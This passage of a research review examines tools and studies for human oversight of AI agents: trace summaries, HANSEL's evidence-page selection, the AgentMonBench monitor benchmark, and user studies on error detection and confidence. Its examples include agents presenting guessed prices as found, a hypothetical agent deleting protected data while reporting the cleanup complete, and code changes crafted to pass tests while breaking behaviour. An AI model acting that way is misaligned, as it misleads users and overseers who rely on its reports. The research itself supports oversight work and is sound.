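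These marks can also be wrong, because the researchers again followed the agent's own account, and a model that assigned the marks automatically could add more errors. In the pizza order, unless whoever assigned the marks had opened the cart, they would have ticked "all three items are in the cart" based on the log. The participant would then have had two reasons to believe the claim, both from the same faulty source.

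## Selecting by machine which steps a person should see

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their summaries and assigned their marks by hand, which works for a few test runs but not for everyday use. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected 100 real coding sessions whose records averaged about 54,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Assuming that four tokens make three words and that a person reads 240 words a minute, the average record would take nearly three hours to read and the longest about 17 hours.

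Someone who runs several agents has even less time for each. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore treats overseeing continuously running agents as a problem of allocating attention, in which the supervisor has to decide which agents to scrutinize. People can't easily make that choice, because they would have to read the whole record to know which parts were worth reading. So a program or a language model has to select first.

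### Irrelevant pages and missing pages

A selection can include steps that don't matter, and it can leave out the one that does. Two rates measure these errors:

precision = relevant items shown ÷ all items shown

recall = relevant items shown ÷ all relevant items

Suppose an agent visits ten pages, four of which contain evidence. A selector shows five of the pages, including three of the four with evidence. Its precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 60% and its recall is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%. Showing all ten pages would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 40%, and the reader would have to read the full trace.

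Researchers often combine the two rates into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 here is about 0.67. It weights precision and recall equally, but recall usually matters more to someone checking an agent's work. An irrelevant page wastes a few seconds, while a missing page may be the only one that shows the error, and the reader can't tell that it is missing.

### How HANSEL selects pages

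HANSEL makes its selection after the run has ended:

1. A program converts the agent's log into HANSEL's standard format.
2. It groups the steps into pages.
3. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the user's question, the agent's answer and the grouped steps. It picks the smallest set of pages that a reader needs to trace or check how the agent reached its answer.
4. The model discards abandoned plans and everything else that does not count as evidence. If the agent set several filters one after another, the model keeps only the step that shows them all in place.
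5. For each remaining page, the model writes a title and a description, and copies out the exact passages that matter, such as a search term, a selected filter or a price.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent took 14 steps across six pages, and HANSEL reduced these to three. The agent had searched in Highland Park, a different city. HANSEL counts search terms as evidence, so it highlighted the wrong location. A selector that kept only the facts in the answer would have left out the search terms and shown a real apartment at its real price.

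An empty selection can also be informative. When another agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia, it wrote that it was answering from "domain knowledge" and relied on no page. HANSEL would show no evidence for this answer, which should make a reader suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues tested the selection on the 96 runs they had labelled by hand. The counts of relevant, irrelevant and missed pages below are calculated from their published percentages.

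| | AssistantBench | Online-Mind2Web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages visited | 146 | 351 | 497 |
| Evidence pages | 36 | 175 | 211 |
| Pages HANSEL selected | 39 | 188 | 227 |
| Evidence pages among them | 32 | 150 | 182 |
| Irrelevant pages among them | 7 | 38 | 45 |
| Evidence pages missed | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| Precision | 82.1% | 79.8% | 80.2% |
| Recall | 88.9% | 85.7% | 86.3% |

HANSEL cut the number of pages by 54% and kept 86% of the evidence pages. Picking the same number of pages (227) at random would have kept about 46% of the evidence pages. HANSEL cut a larger share of pages on AssistantBench, where agents visited many pages that did not help with the task.

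The 29 missed pages are harder to assess. Almost a third of the runs would be missing an evidence page if each came from a different run, but most readers would have had all the evidence pages if the misses came from a few very long runs. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers had studied these 96 runs before designing the system.

Two annotators also checked the 532 passages the model had extracted and judged 446 (83.8%) to be visible on the page and relevant to the answer. In some of the other cases, the model had presented its own reasoning as page content. On the aquarium task, such an error could make a guess of $25 look like a published price. Software could catch many of these cases by searching for each passage in the recorded page. Zhang and colleagues did not measure recall for passages, so HANSEL may have missed relevant text even on pages it selected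 correctly.

### Why support for an answer can hide the evidence against it

HANSEL starts with the agent's answer and looks for the pages that led to it. According to the prompt, evidence "does not need to establish that the final answer is correct". This makes sense for retracing the agent's steps, but a reader who wants to check the answer may need a page that the agent ignored.

Suppose the aquarium agent finds a youth price of $30 on the official site, leaves the site because the page for passes won't load, and then takes a price of $25 from a travel blog. Under its rules, HANSEL would keep the blog and discard the official page as part of an abandoned path. The annotators followed the same rules, so they would not have labelled the official page as evidence either. HANSEL would score 100% for recall on this trace while hiding the best evidence that the answer is wrong. Its recall of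 86.3% therefore does not measure how often it hides evidence against an answer.

An experiment on ordinary documents suggests that the choice of what to highlight affects how many errors people find. In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to look for contradictions between a generated text and its sources. Participants found 27.9% of the contradictions with the plain documents, 23.4% when the display highlighted only supporting sentences, and 51.9% when it also marked contradicting sentences.

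The drop from 27.9% to 23.4% could be chance, so the study does not show that highlighting supporting evidence makes people worse at finding contradictions. But there was no sign that those highlights helped, and Chu and colleagues suspect that readers assumed they covered all the relevant evidence. Human annotators chose the highlights, and an automatic system would make more mistakes. Contradictions are also scarce. In the project's benchmark, annotators found 4,565 supporting pairs of sentences but only 94 contradicting ones, and had to construct over 3,000 more.

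Results for selected passages were more favourable in another experiment. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% were wrong. One group saw the whole article, and another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer and the name of the field, such as "location of the study". A third group got an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

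The selected paragraphs saved time, and participants who read them judged the answers about as accurately as those who had the full article. The explanations saved time too, but people who read them detected fewer errors. The search for paragraphs also started from the AI's answer, but including the field name probably helped, because a search for "location of the study" and "Alberta, Canada" can still find the paragraph about Scotland. The articles were short, and Irons and colleagues suggest that the full text may be better for more complex answers. Their result supports HANSEL's rule of copying passages word for word, because a reader can compare a passage with the answer without first being told what to conclude.

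A system can also start from the task's requirements instead of the answer. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a model that verifies finished runs chooses checks for each requirement and uses the results to decide what to inspect next. It can examine the recorded run and, in some settings, the state in which the agent left the computer. Fixed rules then combine the findings into a verdict of success or failure, with abstention allowed when the evidence is insufficient. If the task requires the youth price to come from the aquarium, that requirement could lead such a verifier to inspect the official page even though the agent abandoned it.

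### Decisions that evidence cannot settle

Some choices need a person's judgement however much evidence the selector finds. In a test by Sun and colleagues, a coding agent had to choose the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups. One setting got 70% of cases right and found every positive case, while the other got 80% right but found only a third of the positive cases. The agent assumed that "best" meant most accurate overall, chose the second setting, and mentioned the assumption only in its final report. Every number was correct, but someone screening for a dangerous disease would probably have preferred the first setting.

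Selecting the steps that support the agent's answer would show where the 80% came from, while selecting the steps where the agent made a decision would show that the user had never said which measure mattered more. Likewise, on the aquarium task, the agent can confirm the weekend price on the ticket page but can't find out there whether the family plans to visit at weekends.

AgentMonBench, which Sun and colleagues released in October 2026, tests how well monitors find decisions like these. The monitors are language models that read an agent's record or code and point a person to what needs checking. The benchmark covers only software and has three subsets of 100 examples each.

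| Subset | How the researchers made it | What the monitor returns |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | They deleted four or five rules on average from a task description, but left the code that follows them | A list of unstated rules, each with a question for the user, the reason it matters and its place in the code |
| SilentSwap | They left the description alone and made five changes to the code that break documented behaviour but pass the existing tests | Five changes, each with its place in the code, the old and new behaviour, and a case that distinguishes them |
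| FeedbackTrace | They cut real SWE-chat sessions just before the user objected to something the agent had done | One decision for the user to confirm, one or two pieces of evidence, and a label for how serious it is |

A SpecGAP example might leave out how to score unanswered questions, a choice that can change which of two AI models ranks higher. In SilentSwap, the code might accept answers with a similar meaning where the description requires an exact match. The researchers ran a separate test for each change to confirm that it altered the intended behaviour.

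FeedbackTrace comes closest to checking an agent's trace. Its correct answers come from decisions that real users challenged, which makes them more realistic than planted errors. But it probably contains few of the subtle decisions that users overlook and most need help with.

### The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph

The pieces of information a monitor needs can be far apart in a long record. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old sessions but keep the saved data. Many steps later, the agent deletes a whole folder, and later still reports that the cleanup is complete. Sun and colleagues designed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph to bring these pieces together.

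An ordinary program builds the graph without a language model. It divides the record into units, each of which is either a paragraph of the agent's text or a tool call with its result. Each unit keeps an identifier and its original position. The program uses explicit clues, such as replies and tool-call links, to group the user's demand, the agent's actions and its response into one "behavior". It then groups the behaviors by task and links each task to the next one and to any earlier task it cites. In the cleanup example, the instruction to keep the data, the deletion and the report would appear side by side.

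For code, the program groups each operation with the condition under which it happens and its result. It then gathers these groups by function and records which functions call or pass data to each other. When the monitor opens a file, the display adds the functions directly linked to the relevant ones.

A fixed program builds the graph, so this step adds no model reasoning that could be mistaken for evidence. The graph keeps nearly all of the agent's work but changes the order, and the monitor selects from it afterwards. HANSEL, by contrast, drops abandoned paths before anyone sees them. For code, the display leaves out more, so relevant lines can be missing before the monitor starts to judge.

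### What the scores measure

Sun and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors, with and without the graph. Without it, the monitor could search the code directly or read the session in its original order. All scores run from 0 to 1, but they reward different things:

- **Semantic F1 (SF1), for SpecGAP:** A judge matches the monitor's findings with the deleted rules. A match scores 1 if it covers the main point and 0.5 if it covers part of it. The total divided by the number of findings gives precision, and divided by the number of deleted rules gives recall. SF1 combines them.
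- **Localization Correctness (LC), for SilentSwap:** A task scores 1 if the monitor correctly locates all five changes, 0.5 for three or four, and 0 for two or fewer. A monitor that located four changes in every task would score only 0.5.
- **Verification Point Alignment (VPA), for FeedbackTrace:** The monitor scores 1 if its description of the decision could replace the reference answer, 0.5 if it names the same decision but leaves something out, and 0 if it names another decision or contradicts the reference.

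The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol on these and the benchmark's six other measures.

| Subset | Measure | What it rewards | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | SF1 | Finding the deleted rules | 0.456 | 0.505 |
| SpecGAP | Question Quality | Asking questions that would settle the rules it found | 0.923 | 0.959 |
| SpecGAP | Localization F1 | Citing the code that contains the rules | 0.501 | 0.569 |
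| SilentSwap | LC | Locating the five changes | 0.428 | 0.570 |
| SilentSwap | Change Correctness | Describing at least four changes fully | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| SilentSwap | Localization Score | Overlap with the exact lines changed | 0.464 | 0.671 |
| FeedbackTrace | VPA | Describing the decision the user challenged | 0.480 | 0.493 |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence Support Score | Citing evidence that proves the reference decision | 0.533 | 0.585 |
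| FeedbackTrace | Evidence Hit Rate | Citing at least one piece of the reference evidence | 0.550 | 0.610 |

The graph helped Sol much more with finding evidence than with interpreting it. On SilentSwap, Sol located more of the changes but described them no better. The VPA gain of 0.013 across 100 sessions amounts to little more than one extra correct decision. GPT-5.6 Terra's VPA fell from 0.513 to 0.508, while its Evidence Hit Rate rose from 0.540 to 0.580. The other seven models all improved on VPA, and Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 0.378 to 0.480.

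Two language models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, scored the measures that require judgement, and the table shows their average. Their scores for LC differed considerably. Sol's gain was 0.055 with GLM-5.2 as judge and 0.230 with Qwen3.7-Max. The Localization Score doesn't depend on a judge, so its rise from 0.464 to 0.671 is better evidence that the graph helped Sol find the changes.

Monitors also perform worse on long records. Across three of the models in Sun and colleagues' study, the average Evidence Hit Rate without the graph was 0.667 for the shortest third of sessions and 0.422 for the longest third. Adding the graph raised the rate for the longest sessions to 0.530, still below the rate for the shortest sessions without it.

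When using the graph, these three models had the complete reference evidence in every FeedbackTrace failure and in roughly 70% to 80% of failures on the two code subsets. Better retrieval would do little for those failures, because the monitor had the relevant text and still misjudged it or chose something else.

### False alarms and human checking

In the main FeedbackTrace test, the monitor was told that every session contained a decision worth raising. In daily use, a monitor also has to decide whether to interrupt the user at all. Sun and colleagues tested this separately with 50 sessions that warranted an alert and 50 that did not. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert for 94% of the sessions that warranted one, but also for 84% of those that did not. GLM-5.3 raised alerts for 54% and 16%, respectively.

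These rates produce many false alarms when important decisions are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sessions contain an important decision. Luna would correctly flag 94 of them and wrongly flag 756 others, so only 11% of its alerts would be useful. GLM-5.3 would correctly flag 54 and wrongly flag 144, so about 27% of its alerts would be useful, but it would miss the other 46 sessions with important decisions. After a week of mostly useless alerts, many users would probably stop reading them.

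Even a good alert helps only if the person understands it and acts on it. For a reader who looks at nothing except the selection:

error detection rate = share of errors the selection reveals × share of those that the reader recognises

If a selector shows the reader 80% of the errors and the reader recognises half of those, the detection rate is 40%. Showing 90% of the errors would raise the detection rate to 45%, but only if the reader stayed equally careful. A reader who trusts the selector more may check each item less closely, and if they recognised only 40% of the errors shown, the detection rate would fall to 36%.

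The scores for HANSEL's page selection and for AgentMonBench measure only what the machine finds. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether people detected more errors with the graph. They built it into a review tool for Codex and tried five research tasks, once with the tool and once without. In one task, the agent without the tool recommended a model that got 90 of 120 test cases right, compared with 86 for the original. With the tool, the agent discovered that eight of the 80 extra training examples came from the test data, told the user, and kept the original model. This was a useful catch, but the agent made it, not a person, and one run per condition is too few to show how reliably it would happen again.

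Better selections may not lead directly to better verdicts. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed the requirements and assumptions for the reader, people found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

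## Linking a short overview to the full record: effects on time and accuracy

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that keeps the full trace and adds a short overview. Each item in the overview links directly to the passages and screenshots it is based on. In their earlier comparison of summaries, readers also had the trace, but they had to search it for the steps that matched an item they doubted.

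With such a design, reading time doesn't have to grow with the length of the run:

reading time = time for the overview + steps opened × time per step

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an overview takes 40 seconds to read and each step takes 20 seconds. A reader who opens three steps needs 100 seconds, whether the trace has 12 steps or 60. Reading every step would take 4 minutes in the short trace and 20 in the long one. However, the reader who opens only three steps will find the error only if one of them reveals it. The reader can still open the others, but needs a reason to do so.

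Of three recent interfaces that apply this idea, one links a list of requirements to the trace, one reopens the web pages the agent used, and one draws the run as a tree.

### Requirements linked to passages in the trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface shows the task, the answer, the full Magentic-UI trace, and a list of requirements and assumptions with a short explanation of each. Icons next to each item represent screenshots, passages of text or pieces of code. Clicking an icon scrolls the trace to the right passage, opens the right screenshot and highlights the relevant part. Clicking a highlighted passage shows which requirement it belongs to. Another button opens the web page itself.

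On the aquarium task, the requirement that the youth price comes from the aquarium would be marked "unknown". Clicking its icon could take the reader to the line where the agent wrote that it would estimate the price. The reader could then check the aquarium's website for the actual price.

### Live pages in the state the agent saw

HANSEL takes the reader to web pages instead of passages in a log. For each page it selects, it opens a working browser window inside its own interface and replays the agent's clicks, scrolling and filter settings. The reader sees the page roughly as the agent saw it, with the relevant passages marked in red. The reader can view all the selected pages at once in a grid, under short titles, or one at a time in a carousel next to a timeline.

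Zhang and colleagues also wanted people to be able to use these pages to correct an answer without starting the task again. In the Detroit apartment search, the agent had looked in Highland Park, but the reader could type "Detroit" into the search box and keep the agent's other settings.

A live page may have changed since the run, though. If the aquarium has raised its prices, HANSEL would show the new ones. That helps a reader who wants the current price, but checking whether the agent misread the page requires a screenshot or the logged observation.

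### A tree of steps with failures marked

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, an interface for the coding agent OpenCode. It divides a job into cards, one for each subtask or subagent. Each card shows the agent's actions as connected points, from the user's request to the outcome. Each point has an icon for the type of action, is larger if the action took longer, and is red if the action failed. Hovering over a point shows details of the action and its output, and clicking the point opens the matching entry in the full record. Users can also return to an earlier step, correct the agent and continue from there on a new branch.

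One user asked the agent to compare two ways of building a chat interface and present the results as a web page. Two subagents worked in parallel, and the branch for one of them contained three red points:

- A search tool had refused a request because the agent had made too many. Later searches worked, so this failure did no harm.
- A command had failed because it was too long. The agent had tried to squeeze all its notes into it.
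- A call to a tool for writing files had failed because the agent did not have access to that tool.

The last two failures had the same cause. Without the tool, the agent could not save its notes normally, and it never produced the web page. The red points showed the user where to look, but not which failures mattered. To find the cause, he opened the last point and read the agent's own summary, which happened to be right.

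An action can also succeed and still lead to a wrong answer. VibeTrace would probably not show the guessed youth price in red if it displayed the aquarium run, because the agent opened the page, scrolled and calculated without any technical failure.

### Thirteen of 24 errors with either display

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the linked requirements with twelve employees of a large technology firm, none of whom had taken part in their earlier studies. Each person checked eight results from AssistantBench, four with the linked overview and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half the results in each condition were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks and the order of the displays across participants, which corrects the main flaw in their comparison of summaries. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.

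Participants answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the result was correct. They could use the browser freely, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

| | Ordinary trace | Linked overview |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong outputs detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean time when an error was detected | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
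| Mean time when an error was missed | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Mean time when a right output was accepted | 208 seconds | 211 seconds |
| Mean time, all outputs | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |

The percentages and times come from the published results. The counts are reconstructed from the published figures and are almost certainly right. Twelve people judged four outputs with each display, giving 48 verdicts per display. With the linked overview, 37 verdicts were correct and nobody rejected a correct output. All 24 verdicts on correct outputs were therefore right, so the other 13 correct verdicts must be detected errors.

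With the ordinary trace, 35 verdicts were correct. If readers rejected x of the right outputs, they accepted 24 − x of them and must have detected 11 + x errors. The published times show that x is 2, because only then do the four groups combine to give the published average of 232.87 seconds:

(13 × 270.79 + 11 × 251.85 + 2 × 151.31 + 22 × 208.39) ÷ 48 = 232.87

With one false rejection the average would be 233.67 seconds, and with three it would be 232.08.

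The error detection rate was 54% with both displays, so the whole gain in accuracy comes from two fewer false rejections. Two verdicts are too few to show that the overview prevents false rejections, and the published effect on overall accuracy is small and uncertain (Hedges' g 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94).

Readers caught the error in 13 of 24 verdicts with each display, but this is too little data to show that the displays are equally good. A standard 95% confidence interval for each rate runs from about 35% to 72%. The interval for the difference between the displays runs from about −28 to 28 percentage points, so the overview might help readers find many more errors or cause them to miss many more. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because both calculations treat the verdicts as independent, even though each person judged two wrong outputs per display and the whole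 study had only four wrong outputs.

A larger study could narrow this down. It would need about 160 verdicts on wrong outputs per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 69%. At two verdicts per person, that means about 80 participants.

The time results are more encouraging. Readers who found an error took 41 seconds less with the linked overview, a medium-sized effect (g −0.65). But the interval includes zero, running from −1.54 to 0.12, or roughly from 91 seconds faster to 9 seconds slower. Readers may also have found different errors with each display. If those with the overview found more of the easy errors, they would look faster for that reason alone.

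Including the time spent on missed errors avoids this problem. Readers spent an average of 262 seconds on each wrong output with the ordinary trace and 232 seconds with the overview. Dividing the total time on wrong outputs by the number of errors found gives about 8.1 minutes per error found with the ordinary trace and 7.1 minutes with the overview.

The overview saved no time on correct outputs. Readers averaged 204 seconds with the ordinary trace and 211 with the overview, including the two false rejections. This matters in daily use, where most outputs may be correct. If only one output in ten were wrong and these averages held, readers would spend about 209 seconds per output with the ordinary trace and 213 with the overview. That gap is too small to be meaningful, but it suggests that the experiment's time saving depends partly on how many wrong outputs it included.

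Participants' comments help explain why the overview did not save more time. Five still found the amount to check overwhelming, and six thought the interface took a lot of learning. Most ignored the short summary of the agent's route, which the researchers had added to provide context. But all of them used the highlights, and one had struggled to find a small detail on a busy screenshot without them. Another liked seeing at once that the agent had chosen the most common dog breed when other breeds were possible, and said that finding such assumptions in the ordinary trace meant they had to "read through a lot".

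### Faster corrections with HANSEL

Zhang and colleagues recruited 14 people at a research university. All had used conversational AI, but eight said they did not use agents. Each person did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with a chat interface that gave the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited. Both interfaces also offered the full trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer and could search the web.

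| | Chat interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all trials | 75.0% (42 of 56) | 82.1% (46 of 56) |
| Correct answers when the agent was right | 89.3% (25 of 28) | 96.4% (27 of 28) |
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% (17 of 28) | 67.9% (19 of 28) |
| Mean time for a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |

The counts are again calculated from the published percentages. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, participants corrected two more answers with HANSEL. The interval for the difference in correction rates runs from about −18 to 32 percentage points, and these rates don't measure how often participants detected errors.

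The saving in time is much more certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, the estimated saving was 43 seconds, with an interval from about 24 to 63. Including trials with wrong answers barely changed the estimate. Participants also rated the effort lower with HANSEL, at 2.89 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.39.

Recordings of the successful trials show where people saved time. With the chat interface, they went back and forth between the agent's answer and their own browser. One participant kept returning to the trace to copy the agent's sorting and filtering steps one at a time. In 10 of the 42 trials, people started the task from scratch in their browser. With HANSEL, they began with a selected page in 44 of 46 trials, and in 23 they never left the interface. With the chat interface, people finished only two trials without opening an outside page.

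HANSEL therefore saved people from rebuilding pages the agent had already found. The saving might have been larger in normal use. Participants controlled the interface through a video call, and six said the pages inside HANSEL were too small to read, so they opened them separately.

However, people rarely opened the full trace when they had HANSEL. They opened it only 5 times in 46 successful trials, compared with 33 times in 42 with the chat interface. A page that HANSEL leaves out may therefore be almost as hard to notice as one that the interface has deleted, even though the reader can always go back to the complete record. With the linked requirements, by contrast, all twelve participants used the trace at some point, probably because the links lead into it.

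The choice of tasks may also have favoured HANSEL. Two of the four wrong answers involved bad filtering or sorting, which is easy to see on a page that still has its settings. The Detroit search, Zhang and colleagues' main example of what HANSEL can do, was also one of the test tasks.

In the two studies combined, readers correctly handled 30 of 52 wrong outputs and 47 of 52 right ones with the ordinary displays, and 32 and 51 with the linked displays. The comparison is loose because "correctly handled" means a correct verdict in one study and a correct answer in the other. Most of the small gain came from right outputs that readers no longer rejected or changed.

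### Large gains on set questions

Yan and colleagues report a much larger improvement. They gave 20 people with experience of coding agents an online questionnaire with ten excerpts from real coding sessions. Each excerpt came with one multiple-choice question about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Each participant saw five excerpts in VibeTrace's format and five as ordinary OpenCode logs, and the researchers swapped the formats for half of the participants.

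Accuracy rose from 76% to 95%, and the average time fell from 99.7 to 44.0 seconds, with 100 answers per format. Both differences are statistically significant.

However, the questions suited the display. Finding where an error occurred is much easier when the display shows failed actions in red. Participants also saw only excerpts of sessions, so they did not have to find the right place in a record of several hours.

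A smaller experiment points in the same direction. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that shows a run at several levels of detail, including an activity feed, a timeline and the raw terminal output. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the standard viewer for the same agent. With AgentGUI, they averaged 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and their accuracy was 93% instead of 80%. Without one score of 50%, average accuracy with the standard viewer would have been about 84%.

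Both viewers in that experiment gave access to the same kinds of information, so the improvement came from making it easier to find. Participants saved the most time on questions about the files the agent had produced (74 seconds) and how long each part of the work had taken (59 seconds). The quiz told participants where to look, which ordinary users would have to work out themselves.

### Why the studies disagree

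| | Linked requirements | HANSEL | VibeTrace | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| What they did | Judged whether an answer was right | Submitted the right answer | Answered set questions about a trace | Answered set questions about a trace |
| Ordinary display | Trace with summaries and screenshots | Answer, source links and trace | Terminal log | Standard trace viewer |
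| Accuracy | 72.9% → 77.1% | 75.0% → 82.1% | 76% → 95% | 80% → 93% |
| Mean time | 233 → 221 seconds | 168 → 130 seconds (correct answers only) | 99.7 → 44.0 seconds | 145 → 90 seconds |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that people given a set question, such as which command failed, already know what to look for. To judge an answer, people also have to choose what to check, before finding it in the record and understanding what it shows.

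correct answers to set questions = found × understood

errors detected = chose the right check × found × understood

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose readers understand 95% of what they find, and a better display raises the share they find from 80% to 100%. Accuracy on set questions then rises from 76% to 95%. If readers choose the right check for only 60% of wrong answers, the same improvement raises error detection from 46% to 57%. With 24 wrong outputs, that is fewer than three extra errors found, too few to distinguish from chance in a study as small as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues'.

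The two kinds of result may therefore reflect the same benefit. But a list of requirements should also help readers choose the right check. If the linked overview had raised that 60% to 90%, readers in this example would have found about 20 of the 24 errors rather than 13, so the list probably did not guide them that well. Nine of the twelve participants checked things that are easy to confirm, such as the arithmetic, and people often missed errors elsewhere in the process.

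A better display can improve judgement when the screen shows everything needed for the check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people judged solutions to school mathematics problems and tried to pick out the wrong step. Readers of plain text detected 73.5% of the errors and took 64.7 seconds. Those who saw the solution as an interactive graph, with lines connecting each number to the calculation that produced it, detected 85.6% and took 57.9 seconds.

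Nobody told these participants which step to check, but the solutions had only four to seven steps, and a reader could recalculate each step from the problem on the screen. Rearranging the aquarium trace, by contrast, would not reveal the real youth price if the agent never found it. Zhou and colleagues also drew their examples from a set in which 450 of 500 solutions contained an error, so looking hard for mistakes was nearly always the right approach. Extra structure does not always help with short reasoning, as Lim and colleagues found with their plan-first format.

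The baseline displays also differed. VibeTrace replaced a plain terminal log, which left a lot of room for improvement. Magentic-UI already had summaries and clickable screenshots, so people who checked answers without the linked overview still had some help navigating the trace.

### How the test conditions affect the results

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand and kept the agent's own errors in them, as in the earlier summaries. They therefore tested careful annotations based on a sometimes unreliable trace. Participants might have reached better verdicts with better evidence about the agent's work, or worse ones with careless automatic annotations.

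HANSEL selected its pages automatically, which makes its time saving more relevant to a real product. But the eight test runs came from the 96 that Zhang and colleagues had studied before designing the system. VibeTrace can build most of its display from OpenCode's record of the run, which already identifies failed actions. It therefore relies less on a model's judgement, but it does not assess whether the result meets the user's requirements.

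A five-minute limit can turn a difference in speed into a difference in accuracy. If a reader needs four minutes with HANSEL and six with the chat interface, only the HANSEL trial ends with a correct answer. Without the limit, both answers might have been correct, with a larger measured gap in time. The limit could explain part of HANSEL's small advantage in accuracy.

The time limit in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study was less strict, since people could continue after the timer turned red. Even so, people took an average of 271 seconds to find an error with the ordinary trace, close to the 300-second limit, and some may have hurried to finish. The limit could also have reduced the measured time saving by discouraging the longest checks.

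Many participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study carried out the task themselves in the browser. The researchers think this may have evened out accuracy between the displays. Someone who looks up the youth price themselves can find the error with either display, so a poor display makes them take longer but doesn't lead them to a wrong verdict. The HANSEL recordings fit this explanation, since people with the chat interface visited more pages and usually still reached the right answer.

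Redoing the task also makes any real benefit harder to detect. In the invented example, the better display raised error detection from 46% to 57%. If readers also find 30% of the remaining errors by doing the task themselves, the figures become 62% and 70%, and the gap shrinks from 11 points to 8.

Few people would put in this much work outside a study. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants said they would want a quicker check, especially for unimportant tasks. In the HANSEL study, a researcher told participants to submit the correct answer and watched every session. Readers who don't redo the task depend much more on what the overview leads them to, so a good overview could help them more than these experiments suggest, and a misleading one could do more harm. Researchers could measure this by closing the browser in half of the trials so that participants can't redo the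 task.

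## Why readers' confidence can rise when error detection does not

People felt surer of their verdicts with both the linked overview and HANSEL, although they caught few or no extra errors. Added confidence is welcome when a verdict is right, but people who feel surer of a wrong verdict have less reason to look again before acting on a bad answer. Average confidence across all verdicts does not show whether it rose for the right ones or the wrong ones.

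### High confidence and useful confidence

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge ten outputs and get seven right. On a 7-point scale, Ana rates her confidence at 6 every time. Ben gives a 5 to each of his seven correct verdicts and a 2 to each of his three wrong ones. Ana is more confident on average (6 against 4.1), but Ben's ratings are more useful. If he rechecks only the verdicts he rated 2, he will recheck exactly the ones he got wrong. Ana can't use her ratings to choose which verdicts to recheck, because they are all the same.

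Psychologists call what Ben has metacognitive sensitivity. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), which tested whether people remember what they made with AI, measures it as a difference between two averages:

sensitivity = average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong

Ben scores 3 and Ana scores 0. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), a result of 0 means that a confidence score is entirely uninformative.

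Calibration is a different property, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) defines as the match between confidence and accuracy. Someone well calibrated who reports 70% confidence across many judgments is right about 70% of the time. For AI systems, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that developers can often fix poor calibration afterwards by adjusting the scores, while fixing poor sensitivity usually requires changing the model. Similarly, if we translated Ana's 6 as "70% sure", she would be perfectly calibrated but still wouldn't know which three answers to recheck.

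We can learn something about sensitivity from a 7-point rating, but very little about calibration. The scale that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used had no percentages attached. A rating of 5 could mean 71% (five sevenths) or 67% (four of the six steps from 1 to 7). It could also mean 83%, since a 1 might stand for 50%, the chance of guessing a yes-or-no question correctly. Nothing in the data favours one of these readings. We can compare the ratings of two groups of verdicts, but only if we assume that people use the scale in similar ways and that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7.

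### Surer about missed errors

The table gives the average ratings from the linked-overview study.

| Verdict | Ordinary trace | Linked overview | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detected | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Error missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Right output accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |
| Right output rejected | 1.50 | No cases | – |
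| All verdicts | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |

Confidence rose most when people missed an error. It also rose when they detected one, and fell slightly when they accepted a right output.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not compare right and wrong verdicts directly, but we can do so by weighting each rating by the reconstructed number of verdicts. For the ordinary trace:

confidence when right = (13 × 3.54 + 22 × 5.05) ÷ 35 = 4.49

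confidence when wrong = (11 × 3.64 + 2 × 1.50) ÷ 13 = 3.31

For the linked overview, where every wrong verdict was a missed error:

confidence when right = (13 × 4.23 + 24 × 4.71) ÷ 37 = 4.54

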